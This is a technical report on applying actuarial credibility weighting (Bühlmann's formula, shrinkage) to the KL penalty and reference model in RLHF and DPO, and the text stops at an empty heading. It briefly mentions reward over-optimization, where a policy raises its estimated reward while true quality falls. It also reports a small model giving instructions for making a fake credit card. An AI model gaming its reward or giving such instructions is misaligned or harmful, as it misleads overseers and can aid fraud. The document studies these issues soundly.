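# Credibility weighting of learned preferences against a reference model

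## The reference model and the penalty for leaving it

Credibility weighting is a method from insurance mathematics for deciding how much to trust a small group's own record when an average over many groups is also available. Training language models raises a similar problem. When developers train a model on human judgments about its answers, they penalize it for drifting away from an earlier version of itself, called the reference model. The penalty limits the damage that sparse or misleading judgments can do, but it also limits how much the model learns from sound ones. Researchers have not settled how large the penalty should be or whether it should shrink as evidence accumulates.

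A language model assigns a probability π(y|x) to each possible response y to a prompt x, and it answers by drawing a response from that distribution. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, call π a policy.

Pretraining, the longest stage, trains the model to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but is a poor assistant. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it continues with George W. Bush and then moves on to the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Instruction tuning corrects this by training the model further on prompts paired with good answers. For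 InstructGPT, the OpenAI system that set the pattern for later work, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors and roughly 13,000 training prompts at this stage.

The reference model, π_ref, is usually a copy of the instruction-tuned model. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that this copy stays frozen for the rest of training and only supplies probabilities, which developers use as a baseline for measuring the changing policy.

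### From comparisons to a reward

In the next step, a rater sees several responses to one prompt and picks the best or ranks them. This step uses comparisons because people find them easy. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) found that raters struggled to give consistent absolute scores, while experiments on synthetic tasks showed that comparisons were almost as useful as scores.

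The Bradley-Terry model turns such choices into numbers. It supposes that each response has a reward r, and that the chance of a rater preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function. If the rewards are equal, a rater has an even chance of choosing A. That chance rises to about 73% if A's reward is one point higher, 88% if it is two points higher, and 98% if it is four points higher. The reward difference is the logarithm of the odds that a rater will choose A. Adding the same amount to every reward for a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so only the differences between rewards matter.

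A reward model is a neural network that estimates r for any prompt and response, including ones no rater has seen. Developers typically start from the instruction-tuned model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and train the resulting model to assign high probability to the raters' choices. When a rater prefers response y_w to y_l for prompt x, the loss is −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

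It is hard to tell how much evidence a learned reward rests on, because a count of comparisons can overstate it. For InstructGPT, labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and each ranking produced 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. When the researchers shuffled all these pairs together as if they were separate observations, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, because comparisons from the same ranking are strongly correlated. They had to group all the pairs from each prompt together. Labelers also agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

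### The objective and its solution

With a reward model in hand, the obvious step would be to train the policy for the highest expected reward. Developers instead maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term is the penalty. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

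The KL divergence between the policy and the reference model is zero when the two distributions match, and it grows large when the policy puts much probability on responses that the reference model would almost never produce. It is not a true distance, since swapping the two distributions changes the result. The coefficient β sets the penalty for each unit of divergence. Summing over all possible responses is infeasible, so the training program samples responses from the current policy and subtracts β times the log ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's from each response's reward.

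This objective has an exact solution, and the proof is short enough to give; *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets it out in a few lines. Fix a prompt and treat the probabilities π(y) as unknowns that must sum to 1. Attach a multiplier λ to that constraint and set the derivative for each response to zero:

r(y) − β · (log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

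Solving for log π(y) gives log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β plus a constant that is the same for every response. Hence

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The best policy is the reference model with each probability multiplied by a factor that increases with reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference model gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2, and the reward model scores B two points higher than A. With β = 1, A keeps its weight of 0.8, while B's weight becomes 0.2 × e², or about 1.48. Dividing B's weight by the sum of the two, 2.28, gives B a probability of about 0.65.

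Suppose A has a reward of 0 and B has a reward of 2. A policy that stays at the reference gets an average reward of 0.40 with no penalty. One that always answers B gets a reward of 2 with a penalty of 1.61, which leaves 0.39, slightly worse than staying at the reference. The 0.65 mixture does better than both, with an average reward of 1.30 and a penalty of 0.47, which leaves 0.82.

How far a reward difference moves the policy from the reference model depends on β. At β = 10, the same two-point advantage raises B's probability only from 0.20 to 0.23. At β = 0.5 it raises B's probability to 0.93, and at β = 0.1 response A has less than one chance in a hundred million. The arithmetic is easiest in log odds, the form that *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses. The policy's log odds equal the reference model's log odds plus the reward difference divided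 by β. In the example, where β = 1, that is −1.39 + 2 = 0.61.

The same formula shows when the penalty outweighs the raters' preference. At β = 2 the sum is −1.39 + 1 = −0.39, which gives B a probability of 0.40. The optimal policy therefore produces A more often, even though about 88% of raters would choose B. The optimization has worked correctly, and the result follows from combining a large penalty with a reference model that strongly favors A.

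### Direct preference optimization

The closed-form solution also makes a shortcut possible. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned the formula around. If the best policy determines the reward, up to a constant for each prompt, then

r(x, y) = β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + a term that depends only on x

Bradley-Terry uses only differences between rewards for the same prompt, so the last term cancels. Substituting the rest into the reward model's loss leaves a loss on the policy itself:

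L = −E[ log σ( β · log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β · log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ) ]

This is direct preference optimization, or DPO. It needs only the stored comparisons, the policy and the frozen reference, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. The two-response example confirms that the optimal policy is the same, since at probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35 with β = 1, the difference inside σ is exactly the two points the example began with. Each update gives the most weight to pairs that the policy's implied rewards rank in the wrong order, and Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

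Yang and colleagues argue that DPO matches the older method only if the reference model does not disfavor the preferred response so heavily that the optimal policy disfavors it too, as happens in the β = 2 case above. Otherwise, they show, a policy can lower its DPO loss by improving on the reference while still giving the rejected response more probability than the preferred one. It is therefore risky to read a falling loss as agreement with raters. But the two methods differ less than Yang and colleagues suggest. With unlimited comparisons and a flexible enough policy, the same reweighted reference minimizes the DPO loss whether or not the condition holds, and the reference and β constrain both methods.

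### Why charge for leaving at all

Developers have given three reasons for the penalty, and they do not all bear on the amount of evidence.

The best-known reason for the penalty is limited trust in the reward. A reward model learns from responses that some earlier policy wrote, and its scores mean little for text unlike those responses. Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy within the range where the reward was valid, and the InstructGPT researchers used it against over-optimization, in which the estimated reward keeps rising while true quality falls. The failures are often easy to spot. Lambert's *Regularization* lists repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that reads well but reaches absurd answers. Another remedy is to collect fresh judgments on the policy's own outputs as it changes. Ziegler and colleagues did this too, and it helped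 greatly in summarizing Reddit posts but made little difference in simpler tasks of writing in a given style.

Another reason for the penalty is to preserve fluency and skills. In those style tasks, raters judged only whether a continuation was, say, positive and happy, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. The reference model therefore supplied criteria for a good answer that raters had not been asked about. For skills, *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) measured how much models forgot of old tasks when trained on new ones. Divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task alone, predicted the forgetting, with a fitted curve explaining 96% of the variance in a toy image task and 71% in language models. This supports staying close to the starting model more than it supports the penalty itself, since the reinforcement learning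 runs had no explicit penalty and still stayed close. A penalty is also not always enough. InstructGPT had one and still got worse on public language benchmarks, so the researchers mixed pretraining text back into the training to recover performance.

The penalty also affects how varied the model's responses are. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that maximizing reward alone puts all probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie, even when the reward is perfect. The penalty prevents this in principle, but how much variety survives depends on β and on the reference model. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, note that linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability, so a weak penalty still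 leaves nearly all the probability on one answer. They add that two responses with equal rewards keep the same ratio of probabilities they had under the reference model, however small β is, so a good answer that the reference model rarely gives stays rare next to an equally good one that it gives often.

A strong penalty can preserve variety in a model's answers but, on some tasks, make it much less likely to find a correct one. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested six values of β on a small model, in tasks where a program can check the answers, and compared the penalty with a method that retrains the model on correct solutions found earlier. On one task, PantryPlan, the largest β, 0.3, left the answers at least as varied as at the start, with a diversity score of 0.93 against an initial 0.91. The model found a correct solution within eight attempts 83%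 of the time, slightly more often than with retraining. On another task, MathIR, the same β cut that success rate to 21%, compared with 82% for retraining.

### One number for every prompt

Even so, β is normally a single number for a whole training run. Ziegler and colleagues sometimes varied it, but only to reach a chosen total divergence, because runs with the same β could end at quite different distances from the reference, which made them hard to compare. Their controller raised β by up to 2% per step when the policy had moved too far and lowered it when the policy had moved too little. It did not adjust β for the number of judgments behind a reward. Lambert says in *Lecture 10* that practitioners have since returned to a small fixed β, and that many recipes in which a program checks the answers use no penalty at all.

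If 25 raters compare A with B and 22 choose B, Bradley-Terry fitted to those choices alone puts B's advantage at log(22/3), or 1.99. If 1,000 raters compare them and 880 choose B, the advantage is again 1.99. The formula uses the estimated reward but not its uncertainty, so with β = 1 the policy's probability for B moves to the same 0.65 in both cases. Yet the usual 95% interval for the advantage runs from about 0.8 to 3.2 in the smaller sample and from 1.8 to 2.2 in the larger. If the true value lay at the bottom of the wider interval, the right probability for B would be about 0.35, and A, the reference model's favorite, would still be the more likely answer.

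With a single comparison, a larger reward difference always fits the observed choice better, so the best fit is infinite and the policy would abandon A at any β. Real reward models avoid this because the network shares what it learns across prompts and because developers stop training early. Ziegler and colleagues made only one pass through their data for this reason. Because of that sharing, a prompt with no comparisons of its own may have a reward that is well supported by thousands of similar prompts, or a badly supported one that looks the same. Any rule that weights rewards by evidence must therefore specify what counts as evidence for a given prompt.

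Actuaries weight a group's own insurance records by a credibility factor that rises toward 1 as observations accumulate. The standard objective has no equivalent rule for setting the penalty weight β. Korbak and colleagues, who read the reference model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence about it, conceded that their account gave limited guidance on choosing training settings, which include β. More comparisons would make the reward more trustworthy, but they would not protect a skill that no rater tested or the variety that reward maximization destroys, so even a perfectly measured preference would not by itself justify setting β to zero.

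## How actuaries weigh a small group's record against the whole portfolio

Credibility theory grew out of workers' compensation, the insurance that pays employees who are injured at work. In the 1910s American insurers sorted employers into classes, such as machine shops or textile mills, and charged each class a common rate. A large employer with few accidents could reasonably object that it was paying for other firms' injuries. A small employer with a clean year could make the same complaint, but with weaker evidence, because its record might have been luck. Insurers had to decide how large an employer must be before its own claims could set its rate.

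Mowbray (1914), in *How Extensive a Payroll Exposure Is Necessary to Give a Dependable Pure Premium?*, asked how much experience a whole class needs before its pure premium (the expected cost of claims, before expenses and profit) is dependable. In his main example, he wanted a 90% chance of being within 10% of the true figure. That required 4,605 workers for temporary disabilities, which struck about 5.5% of workers a year, and 448,264 for fatal accidents, which struck 0.06%. The headcounts differ by a factor of almost 100, but the expected numbers of claims are close, at about 254 disabilities and 269 deaths, because the reliability of a record depends mainly on how many claims it contains.

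### A threshold for full credibility

Actuaries turned this test into a rule for individual groups, known as limited-fluctuation credibility. *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory*, a chapter of an online textbook, derives it as follows. Suppose the number of claims follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare, independent events, with mean λ. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so the standard deviation is √λ. If the count is to stay within 5% of its mean, the margin is 0.05λ, or 0.05√λ standard deviations. A normal variable stays within 1.645 standard deviations of its mean 90% of the time. Setting 0.05√λ equal to 1.645 gives

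λ = (1.645/0.05)² ≈ 1,082 claims

A group with at least 1,082 claims has full credibility, and the insurer rates it on its own record alone. If the insurer is estimating total cost and claims vary in size, the threshold rises by a factor of 1 + (standard deviation/mean)² of claim size. If the standard deviation is twice the mean, the threshold is about 5,400 claims.

A smaller group's estimate is a weighted average of its own record and the collective rate. The weight on its own record is the credibility factor Z, and the collective rate, called the complement of credibility, gets the remaining 1 − Z. Under the limited-fluctuation rule, Z = √(n/1,082) for a group with n claims, so a group with 270 claims gets a weight of about one half. The square root makes every smaller group's estimate fluctuate as much as that of a group with 1,082 claims, which is just enough for full credibility. If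 one observation has variance s², the group's average has variance s²/n, and multiplying the average by Z multiplies its variance by Z², or n/1,082, which gives s²/1,082 for any n.

The rule is easy to apply, but the textbook *Loss Models* objects, in *Problems with the approach*, that nothing guides the choice of the probability and the tolerance. Those choices greatly affect the weight a group's record gets. The 270 claims that get half weight with a 5% tolerance get almost full weight with Mowbray's 10%. *Credibility*, a chapter on the mathematics of non-life insurance, uses a 95% probability and a 3% tolerance, which raises the threshold for full weight to 4,268 claims.

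A more serious fault is that the formula does not account for how much groups really differ. If all machine shops were equally dangerous, any difference between their records would be due to chance, and the right weight for a shop's own record would be zero. If some were ten times as dangerous as others, even a short record would be informative. The square-root rule gives a record of 270 claims half weight in both cases.

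The rule also treats the collective rate as exact. Baron, Ye and Chattopadhyay (2021), in *Limited-Fluctuation Credibility under Uncertain Priors*, dropped that assumption and limited the fluctuations of both the group record and the collective rate. Noise in the group record then sets an upper limit on Z, and noise in the collective rate sets a lower one. When both are noisy, the lower limit can exceed the upper, leaving no acceptable value of Z. This is a fair warning that the estimate is poor, but an insurer who has to quote a rate still needs the best mixture available.

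### From Whitney to Bühlmann

Whitney (1918), in *The Theory of Experience Rating*, had already identified the missing quantity. He argued that the weight on an employer's record should rise with its size and with the spread of true hazards within its class. Assuming that those hazards followed a normal distribution, he derived an approximate weight. For a class with accident probability P and a well-established rate, it simplifies to

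n / (n + P(1 − P)/τ²)

Here n is the number of workers observed, τ² is the variance of true hazards between employers, and P(1 − P) is the variance of a single yes-or-no observation. Whitney also showed that the employer's record deserves more weight when the class rate rests on little data. But he thought measuring the spread separately for every class was "utterly out of the question" in practice.

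The Swiss actuary Hans Bühlmann later showed that the formula needs no normal distribution. *Experience Rating and Credibility* (Bühlmann, 1965), a report to a colloquium in Lucerne printed in 1967, starts from a portfolio in which each group has an unobserved true mean μ. Across groups, these means have average m and variance τ². A single observation varies around its group's μ with a variance that averages s² over the portfolio. The average of a group's n observations is X̄. Bühlmann looked for the constants a and b that minimize the average squared error of a + bX̄ as an estimate of μ.

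The error has two parts:

a + bX̄ − μ = b(X̄ − μ) + (a − (1 − b)μ)

The term b(X̄ − μ) is the noise in the record, and its average square is b²s²/n. The other term depends only on the group's true mean. Because the noise averages zero within every group, the two terms are uncorrelated and their average squares add. The best choice of a is (1 − b)m, which leaves a total of

b² · s²/n + (1 − b)² · τ²

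A larger b admits more noise, and a smaller b suppresses more of the true difference between groups. Setting the derivative to zero gives b · s²/n = (1 − b) · τ². The solution for b is the credibility factor:

estimate = Z · X̄ + (1 − Z) · m, where Z = n/(n + k) and k = s²/τ²

The credibility constant k is the number of observations at which a group's own record gets half the weight. It is large when individual observations are noisy and small when groups differ widely. With the best weight Z on the group's record, the average squared error is (1 − Z)τ², where τ² is the variance of the true means across groups. This is smaller than the error from using either the group's record or the collective mean alone.

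Suppose a class of employers costs an average of 10 per worker per year, and one employer's record averages 16. If the true costs of employers have a variance of 9 and the cost of a single worker-year has a variance of 1,800, then k = 1,800/9 = 200. With 50 worker-years of data, Z = 50/(50 + 200) = 0.2 and the estimate is 0.2 × 16 + 0.8 × 10 = 11.2. With 800 worker-years, Z = 0.8 and the estimate is 14.8.

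At 50 worker-years, the employer's own record has a typical error of 6, compared with 3 for the collective rate. An insurer that had to choose one should use the collective rate, but mixing the two lowers the typical error to 2.7. At 800 worker-years, the record's error is 1.5 and the mixture's is 1.3. If employers were more alike, with a variance of 1 between them, k would be 1,800. The same 800 worker-years would then get a weight of only 0.31, and the estimate would be 11.8.

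Bühlmann's formula also accounts for how much true claim rates vary between groups, which the square-root rule ignores. For Poisson claims, the results in *Credibility* imply Z = E/(E + 1/c²), where E is the expected number of claims and c is the standard deviation of the groups' true claim rates divided by the average rate. For a group with 270 expected claims, Z is 0.99 if true rates typically differ from the average by 50%, 0.73 if they differ by 10%, and 0.20 if they differ by 3%.

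Under Bühlmann's formula, Z approaches 1 as the group's record grows but never reaches it. The weight on the collective is k/(n + k), or about k/n when n is much larger than k, so doubling a long record roughly halves that weight. Richman (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models*, calls credibility "an early actuarial scaling law", by analogy with formulas for how a neural network's error falls as its training data grow.

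Richman found slower improvement when he trained neural networks on motor insurance data. For the best of them, the gap to the lowest achievable error shrank in proportion to n^(−0.409), so each doubling of the data removed only about 25% of the gap. He suggests a more general curve, Z = n^α/(n^α + k^α), which gives Bühlmann's formula when α = 1. With k = 200 and α = 0.409, a group would need about 5,900 observations to reach a weight of 0.8, compared with 800 under Bühlmann's formula. The analogy is loose, because the exponent describes a network's error over a whole portfolio, not the right weight for one group. Still, a learning system need not improve at the 1/n rate, which follows from Bühlmann's assumptions.

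### Estimating k from the portfolio

Bühlmann remarked that nobody had yet tried to estimate the two variances from data. In 1970 he and Erwin Straub developed a model that allows this and also handles groups of unequal size. If a group's result for one year is an average over units of exposure, such as worker-years, its noise variance is s² divided by the number of units. The same derivation then gives Z = w/(w + k), where w is the group's total exposure over all years, and the group's average weights each year by its exposure.

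The noise variance s² comes from the scatter of each group's yearly results around that group's own average. The between-group variance is harder to estimate, because group averages differ partly through noise. The remedy is to subtract the noise. When every group has n observations,

estimated τ² = (variance of the group averages) − (estimated s²)/n

In an example from *Credibility*, two companies have three years of claims each, with averages of 8 and 12 and an estimated noise variance of 5. The variance of the two averages is 8, so the estimate of τ² is 8 − 5/3, or 6.33. This gives Z = 0.79 and moves the companies' estimates to 8.42 and 11.58. In another example, the groups have 160 and 335 units of exposure and k is about 138, so their own records receive weights of 0.54 and 0.71.

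The subtraction can give a negative number. In a variant of the two-company example, both companies average 8 and the noise variance is 22.5, so the estimate of τ² is 0 − 7.5 = −7.5. *Credibility* advises abandoning the method in this case. Actuaries commonly replace the negative number with zero, which makes k infinite and Z zero, so every group pays the collective rate.

With so few groups, however, a negative estimate is weak evidence that they are alike. If the true between-group variance were 6.33, as the first example suggested, and the noise variance were known to be 22.5, two companies with normally distributed data would still produce a negative estimate more than half the time. With 20 companies, the rate would fall to about one in twenty. Longer records for the same two companies would reduce the noise in their averages, but the spread of a whole population is hard to estimate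 from two means, even if they are known exactly, so estimating k well takes many groups.

An actuary can sometimes estimate k even when each group has only one observation, if theory supplies the noise variance. *Credibility* gives an example in which 340 theft insurance policyholders made 210 claims in one year, an average of 0.618 each. Under the Poisson model, the noise variance is also 0.618. The observed variance was 0.706, which leaves 0.088 for true differences between policyholders. So k is about 7 years, and one year of data gets a weight of 0.125. For a policyholder with two claims, the estimate rises from 0.618 claims a year to 0.791. The result depends heavily on the Poisson assumption, since a slightly larger noise variance would leave no variance for true differences.

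Insurers still use these methods. In *Credibility Clustering for Experience Rating*, van Rijn, Weber and Merz (2026) sorted economic sectors into risk groups for group life insurance, where yearly death rates run from 0.01% to 1%. Ordinary clustering places many small sectors with no deaths in the best risk group, and a single death can move a sector from the best group to the worst. To avoid this, the researchers applied Bühlmann-Straub weights before clustering. On data from a large European insurer, their groups were more stable over time than those from two versions of ordinary clustering.

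### When the formula is the full Bayesian answer

A Bayesian statistician would start from a complete probability distribution for the groups' true means, update it with a group's record, and take the average of the result. No other estimate has a smaller average squared error. Bühlmann preferred to justify setting premiums this way on the grounds that groups sharing a given record pay, on average, exactly what they cost.

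But the Bayesian calculation requires the full distributions and is often intractable, as Padayachy, Richman and colleagues (2025) note in *In-Context Learning Enhanced Credibility Transformer*. Bühlmann's formula is the best approximation that is linear in the data, and it needs only m, s² and τ².

In some models the approximation is exact. Suppose that each observation is a claim or no claim, and that the claim probability varies between groups according to a Beta distribution with parameters a and b. This is a flexible family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1, with mean a/(a + b). After y claims in n observations, the Bayesian estimate is

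(a + y)/(a + b + n) = Z · (y/n) + (1 − Z) · a/(a + b), where Z = n/(n + a + b)

So k equals a + b, and the distribution acts like a + b earlier observations, a of which were claims. With a = 2 and b = 18, the collective rate is 10% and k is 20. A group with 5 claims in 20 observations has an observed rate of 25% and an estimated rate of 17.5%.

William Jewell showed in 1974 that the Bayesian estimate is also a weighted average of the group's own mean and the portfolio mean for a broad class of models, the exponential families with conjugate priors. Actuaries call this exact credibility. Besides the Beta-binomial case, it holds for Poisson counts with gamma-distributed rates and normal data with normally distributed means.

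Outside such models, the formula can go wrong for unusual records. *Credibility* describes a portfolio in which half the drivers average 0.05 claims a year and the other half 0.15. The noise variance is 0.1 and the between-driver variance 0.0025, so k = 40 and a single year has a weight of 1/41. The two methods give these expected claims for the following year:

| Claims in the first year | Bayesian estimate | Credibility formula |
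|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.098 | 0.098 |
| 1 | 0.123 | 0.122 |
| 2 | 0.139 | 0.146 |
| 3 | 0.146 | 0.171 |

For a driver with three claims in a year, the formula predicts a rate of 0.171, although no driver in the portfolio has a true rate above 0.15. Only about one driver in 4,000 has that many claims, so the mistake barely affects the average squared error that the formula minimizes. The mistake matters more to anyone who cares about extreme cases.

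### The link to James-Stein estimation

Statisticians use the term shrinkage for pulling a noisy estimate toward a common value, and pulling harder when the estimate rests on less data. They apply it to many kinds of averages, including raters' scores. Willard James and Charles Stein reached a similar formula in 1961 without assuming that the true means came from any distribution. They studied several averages with normal noise of equal, known variance. With three or more such averages, shrinking them all toward a fixed point by an amount calculated from the data lowers the expected total squared error, whatever the true means are.

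A version that shrinks toward the overall average needs at least four groups. Let G be the number of groups, V the noise variance of each group's average, and S the sum of the squared deviations of those averages from the overall average. The weight on a group's own record is then

Z = 1 − (G − 3)V/S

Putting the portfolio estimate of τ² into Bühlmann's formula gives Z = 1 − (G − 1)V/S, which is nearly the same when there are many groups. Both are empirical Bayes methods, which use the data from all the groups to estimate the prior distribution.

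The James-Stein guarantee applies to the total error over all groups, so shrinkage can make the estimate for an exceptional group worse. In the example with 50 worker-years and k = 200, an employer whose true cost is 16 will receive an estimate of 11.2 on average. Shrinkage still has a smaller expected squared error for this employer than the raw record does, because the record is so noisy. The raw record has the smaller expected error only when the true cost is more than about 7.3 from the collective rate of 10, which is true of about one employer in 70 if true costs follow a normal distribution.

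### What the formula assumes

*Credibility Counting the Cost*, a paper for practicing actuaries, warns that the standard formulas rest on "shaky assumptions" and that credibility is easy to overestimate. The main assumptions are that groups are exchangeable, observations are independent, a group's true mean stays constant, and its record is unbiased.

Groups are exchangeable if, before looking at their records, the insurer has no reason to expect one to be riskier than another. If it does, the collective mean is the wrong complement to shrink toward, and choosing a better one is a separate problem. Problems can remain even with a good complement. *Credibility* notes that insurers who already charge some drivers more because of their age or car can penalize them twice by applying the same credibility adjustment to everybody. These drivers' claims partly reflect risks they have already paid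 for.

Independence means that, once a group's true mean is fixed, one observation carries no information about another. Mowbray excluded coal mining and blasting from his tests because an explosion that injures 50 workers violates this assumption. If every pair of observations in a group has a noise correlation of just 0.01, then 800 observations reduce the noise only as much as 89 independent ones would, and Z in the earlier example falls from 0.8 to 0.31. Bühlmann pointed out that the derivation still holds if the correct variance of the group's average replaces s²/n, but the actuary has to know that variance.

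The basic formula also gives a claim from 20 years ago the same weight as one from last year. *Credibility* calls this a strong assumption that data often contradict. Mowbray had a similar concern that employees might gradually become more willing to claim the workers' compensation benefits due to them. A long record would then describe conditions that no longer held.

A biased record is the hardest problem, because collecting more of the same data doesn't help. Suppose an employer reports only three quarters of its claim costs, so that a true cost of 16 appears as 12. As n grows, Z approaches 1 and the estimate settles at 12. An actuary who suspects such errors can include them in the model. If bias averages zero over the portfolio, has variance c² between groups and is unrelated to their true means, the derivation gives

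Z = τ² / (τ² + c² + s²/n)

Z now stays below τ²/(τ² + c²), however large n becomes. If the biases are typically as large as the true differences between groups, a group's own record never gets more than half the weight.

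## The credibility formula applied to a language model's policy

A reward learned from a few comparisons partly reflects chance, as a small employer's claims record does. Bühlmann's credibility factor can determine how far that reward should move a policy from its reference model. No published work appears to apply this factor to the KL penalty by name, so the derivation below is this report's own, although each step is standard.

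### Shrinking the reward

Take one prompt, and let r(y) be the reward that n comparisons suggest for response y. Credibility weighting replaces r(y) with a mixture of r(y) and a prior mean. Set the prior mean to zero for every response. This assumes that, without evidence, no response deserves more probability than the reference model gives it, which is more reasonable for some reference models than for others. The mixture is then

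Z · r(y) + (1 − Z) · 0 = Z · r(y), where Z = n/(n + k)

Putting this into the formula for the optimal policy gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(Z · r(y)/β)

Let π_full be the policy that trusts the estimate fully, so that π_full(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β). Then exp(r(y)/β) is proportional to π_full(y)/π_ref(y), and raising that ratio to the power Z gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1−Z) · π_full(y)^Z

In log odds, this is the actuary's weighted average again. The reference model's log odds get the weight 1 − Z, and those of the fully trusting policy get Z. The same policy also results from leaving the reward alone and raising the penalty from β to

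β/Z = β · (1 + k/n)

In the earlier example, the reference model gave response B a probability of 0.20, the estimated advantage of B over A was 2, and β was 1. Suppose k = 20. With 5 comparisons, Z is 0.2, the penalty is 5, and B's probability rises only to 0.27. With 80 comparisons, Z is 0.8, the penalty is 1.25, and B's probability rises to 0.55, compared with 0.65 under full trust in the estimate.

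Rewards are on a log-odds scale, where one comparison between evenly matched responses has a noise variance of about 4, so k = 20 implies that true advantages have a variance of 0.2. Their typical size is then 0.45, at which raters choose the better response 61% of the time. If most differences are that small, an estimated advantage of 2 from 5 comparisons is probably mostly luck. If the typical advantage were 1, k would be 4 and the same 5 comparisons would get a weight of 0.56.

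As evidence accumulates, the penalty β + βk/n falls toward β, not zero. The first term keeps the policy close to the reference model even when the reward is exact, and the second protects against noise in the reward. In ordinary training, one coefficient serves both purposes, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the reference model as both "a language prior and a trust region". If β is 1 and k is 20, a fixed penalty of 2 is right for prompts with 20 comparisons, too weak for prompts with 5, and too strong for prompts with 500.

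The guard is proportional to β, so a developer who sets β to zero loses it. Without a penalty, the optimal policy always gives the highest-scoring response, and multiplying every reward by the same Z doesn't change which response that is. Credibility weighting then matters only if some responses have more evidence behind them than others. A response with an estimated reward of 3 from 5 comparisons has a shrunken reward of 0.6, which ranks it below a response with an estimated reward of 1 from 80 comparisons, whose shrunken reward is 0.8. With unequal weights, adding a constant to every estimated reward can change the policy, so the developer has to choose the zero point. Rafailov and colleagues mention that earlier projects normalized rewards to average zero for each prompt, which is one way to choose it.

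Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) proved the mixture formula in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*. They showed that changing the penalty from β to β/λ always gives a geometric mixture of the reference model and one trained model, with λ as the weight on the trained model. Setting λ = Z gives the credibility-weighted policy. To try out penalties without retraining, they run both models side by side and average their logits, the unnormalized log probabilities of the next token (a word or piece of a word), with weights 1 − λ and λ. This is an approximation, because the exact mixture requires a sum over all complete responses, and it doubles the time and memory needed to generate text. But it allows a different weight for each user or task, so a developer could in principle apply a separate Z to every prompt after a single training run.

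One of their examples shows the effect of low credibility. They asked Zephyr-7b, a small open model, how to make a fake credit card. With λ = 0, it gave instructions. With λ = 1/6, it said that it did not condone crime but still offered a general overview. With λ = 1, it advised against the idea. Shrinking toward the reference model brings back its faults along with its fluency. At λ = 10, the text began to lose coherence, but Bühlmann's factor never exceeds 1, so it stays out of that range. *DeRaDiff* (2026), which applies the method to diffusion models, also found that weights between 0 and 1 were the most stable and worked best.

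### Why the posterior mean is enough on average

One might expect a cautious developer to go further and charge extra for uncertainty, beyond shrinking the estimate. For average performance, this is unnecessary. Suppose the data leave a posterior distribution over the true reward R. Averaging the training objective over that distribution gives

E[ Σ π(y) · R(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ] = Σ π(y) · E[R(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

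The reward enters the objective linearly and the KL term doesn't depend on it, so the optimal policy depends only on the reward's posterior mean. Two rewards with the same posterior mean give the same optimal policy, even if one is nearly certain and the other is highly uncertain. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proves this for the case without a KL penalty, adapting a 2007 result by Ramachandran and Amir. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the same linearity to show that the optimal policy for the mean reward minimizes expected regret.

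The loss from using the wrong weight is also easy to calculate. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates a proof that the objective equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence from the policy in question to the optimal one. In the example, with 5 comparisons, trusting the reward fully loses 0.31 units of reward on average relative to the credibility-weighted policy, while staying at the reference model loses only 0.01. With 80 comparisons, the losses are 0.02 and 0.26, respectively.

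Shrinkage also corrects an error that optimization makes worse. Suppose that a prompt has 100 possible responses whose true rewards have a standard deviation of 1, that k = 20, and that each response has 5 comparisons. The highest estimate will be about 5.6 on average, but the true reward of that response will average only about 1.1. Multiplying the estimate by Z = 0.2 corrects for this difference. *Valuing Winners* (2026) examines the same problem in experiments that compare several treatments and report the result of the best one. It tests a correction of the same kind, based on a 2006 proposal by Smith and Winkler. Like credibility, that correction works less well when there are few groups or when a group is exceptional.

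The linearity argument holds only if the posterior is correct and stays fixed while the policy changes. If the prior is too wide, the posterior mean still gives the comparison data too much weight. If the next round of comparisons will use the policy's answers, a response with an uncertain reward can be worth trying for the information alone. A developer who cares more about avoiding bad cases than about the average may also have good reason to penalize uncertainty, a practice called pessimism.

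### Updating beliefs about responses or about rewards

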